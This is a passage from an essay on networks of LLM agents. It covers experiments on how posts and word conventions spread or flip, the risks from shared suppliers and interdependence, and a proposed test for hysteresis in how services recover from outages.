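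Studies of networks of large language model (LLM) agents measure how behaviour spreads. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, built networks of 1,000 agents that used a small open model. Each agent was told how many of its contacts had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. The researchers started with a small fraction of agents that had already shared the post and recorded how far it spread.

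In a sparse network with a mean degree of 2, the final reach of three of the four posts rose gradually as more agents shared them at the start. The final reach of the fourth, which supported gun rights, jumped to about 73% when about 1.6% of the agents had shared it at the start. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared this post, shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. The same agents in the same network can produce a smooth or an abrupt change, depending on how strongly each agent responds to a single contact. With a mean degree of 5, the change was generally abrupt.

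More links usually made it easier for a post to spread widely. If what spreads is an error, more links tend to make the agents more vulnerable, whereas in the percolation models more connectivity links protect a network. Nagaraj and Lee's model also has a percolation threshold, beyond which harm can spread from agent to agent. They recommend dividing the agents into separate segments, but in the percolation models this would weaken a power grid. An engineer can't decide from a map of agents whether to add or remove links unless the map also shows what the links carry.

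These cascades do not test hysteresis, because an agent that has shared a post never withdraws it. Passaro and colleagues come closer to testing it by simulating populations of up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words. To keep the calculations manageable, they used response probabilities that earlier researchers had measured in four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. After a population had settled on one word, they introduced committed agents that always used the other, and measured how many it took to switch the whole population.

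In the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to switch the population was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the nodes with the fewest links. For most of the language models, populations on networks were easier to switch than populations in which every agent could meet every other. Estimates that ignore the network can therefore overstate how stable a population is.

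Passaro and colleagues tested the change from each word to the other. If both changes require committed agents, a population without any can keep using either word, depending on which it adopted first. This dependence on the past defines hysteresis. But the experiment didn't gradually add and then remove committed agents, so it doesn't trace a hysteresis loop. Also, only the agents' choice of word changed, and all of them kept working.

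### Inherited fragility, shared suppliers or unknown dependencies

The argument that agents will inherit the fragility of interdependent networks depends on how they may come to be used. If agents take over the repair of the systems they run on, a dependence that now runs mainly one way becomes mutual. Past experience may offer little reassurance, because the percolation models have thresholds. An operator could see only gradual failures, as with the coupled superconductors at low currents, until agents had taken on enough essential work. The argument is a reasonable warning, but it depends on dependencies that are not yet common or strict, and on agents needing one another more than most of them appear to.

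People who see mainly a shared-supplier risk can cite actual outages. A common facility is enough to explain why Claude and Grok failed together, and both recovered within hours. On this view, the remedy is to use independent suppliers, and cascade models distract from it. Nagaraj and Lee's results support limiting shared dependence on any one model, because monitoring a fleet of agents does not remove the common fault. But this view assumes the provider will recover. Retries and failed automatic repairs can prolong an outage that began with one supplier, so one incident can include both a common-mode failure and a self-sustaining one.

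Other researchers would map the dependencies before choosing a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody in the AI supply chain sees the whole system. The company that develops a model does not know how customers will use it, and the customers may not know its weaknesses. Suppliers keep some risks confidential, and other risks arise only when their technologies interact. The outage of 3 September supports this argument because outsiders could not tell whether the three failures were connected. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to track which policyholders rely on the same AI systems.

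But a map alone would not settle the question, because the strength of the dependencies also matters, and it changes as companies sign new contracts and give agents more authority. A map would show that Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, but not how much of Claude would fail if the data centre did, how many agents would then retry, or whether engineers could make repairs without those agents.

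A direct test of hysteresis could use a copy of a service that has agents as both users and first responders. Researchers would reduce its capacity step by step until tasks began to fail, then restore it step by step, recording the share of tasks completed at each step. They could repeat the test with retries limited, with the agents' repair permissions removed, and with a second provider available, which would show which of these changes affects any gap between the decline and recovery curves. Neither of the two network experiments described here included such a test. After the July outage, OpenAI said it would expand its tests of how services recover from the loss of a region. Those tests could provide part of the answer if they also measured the conditions under which a failed service starts working again.
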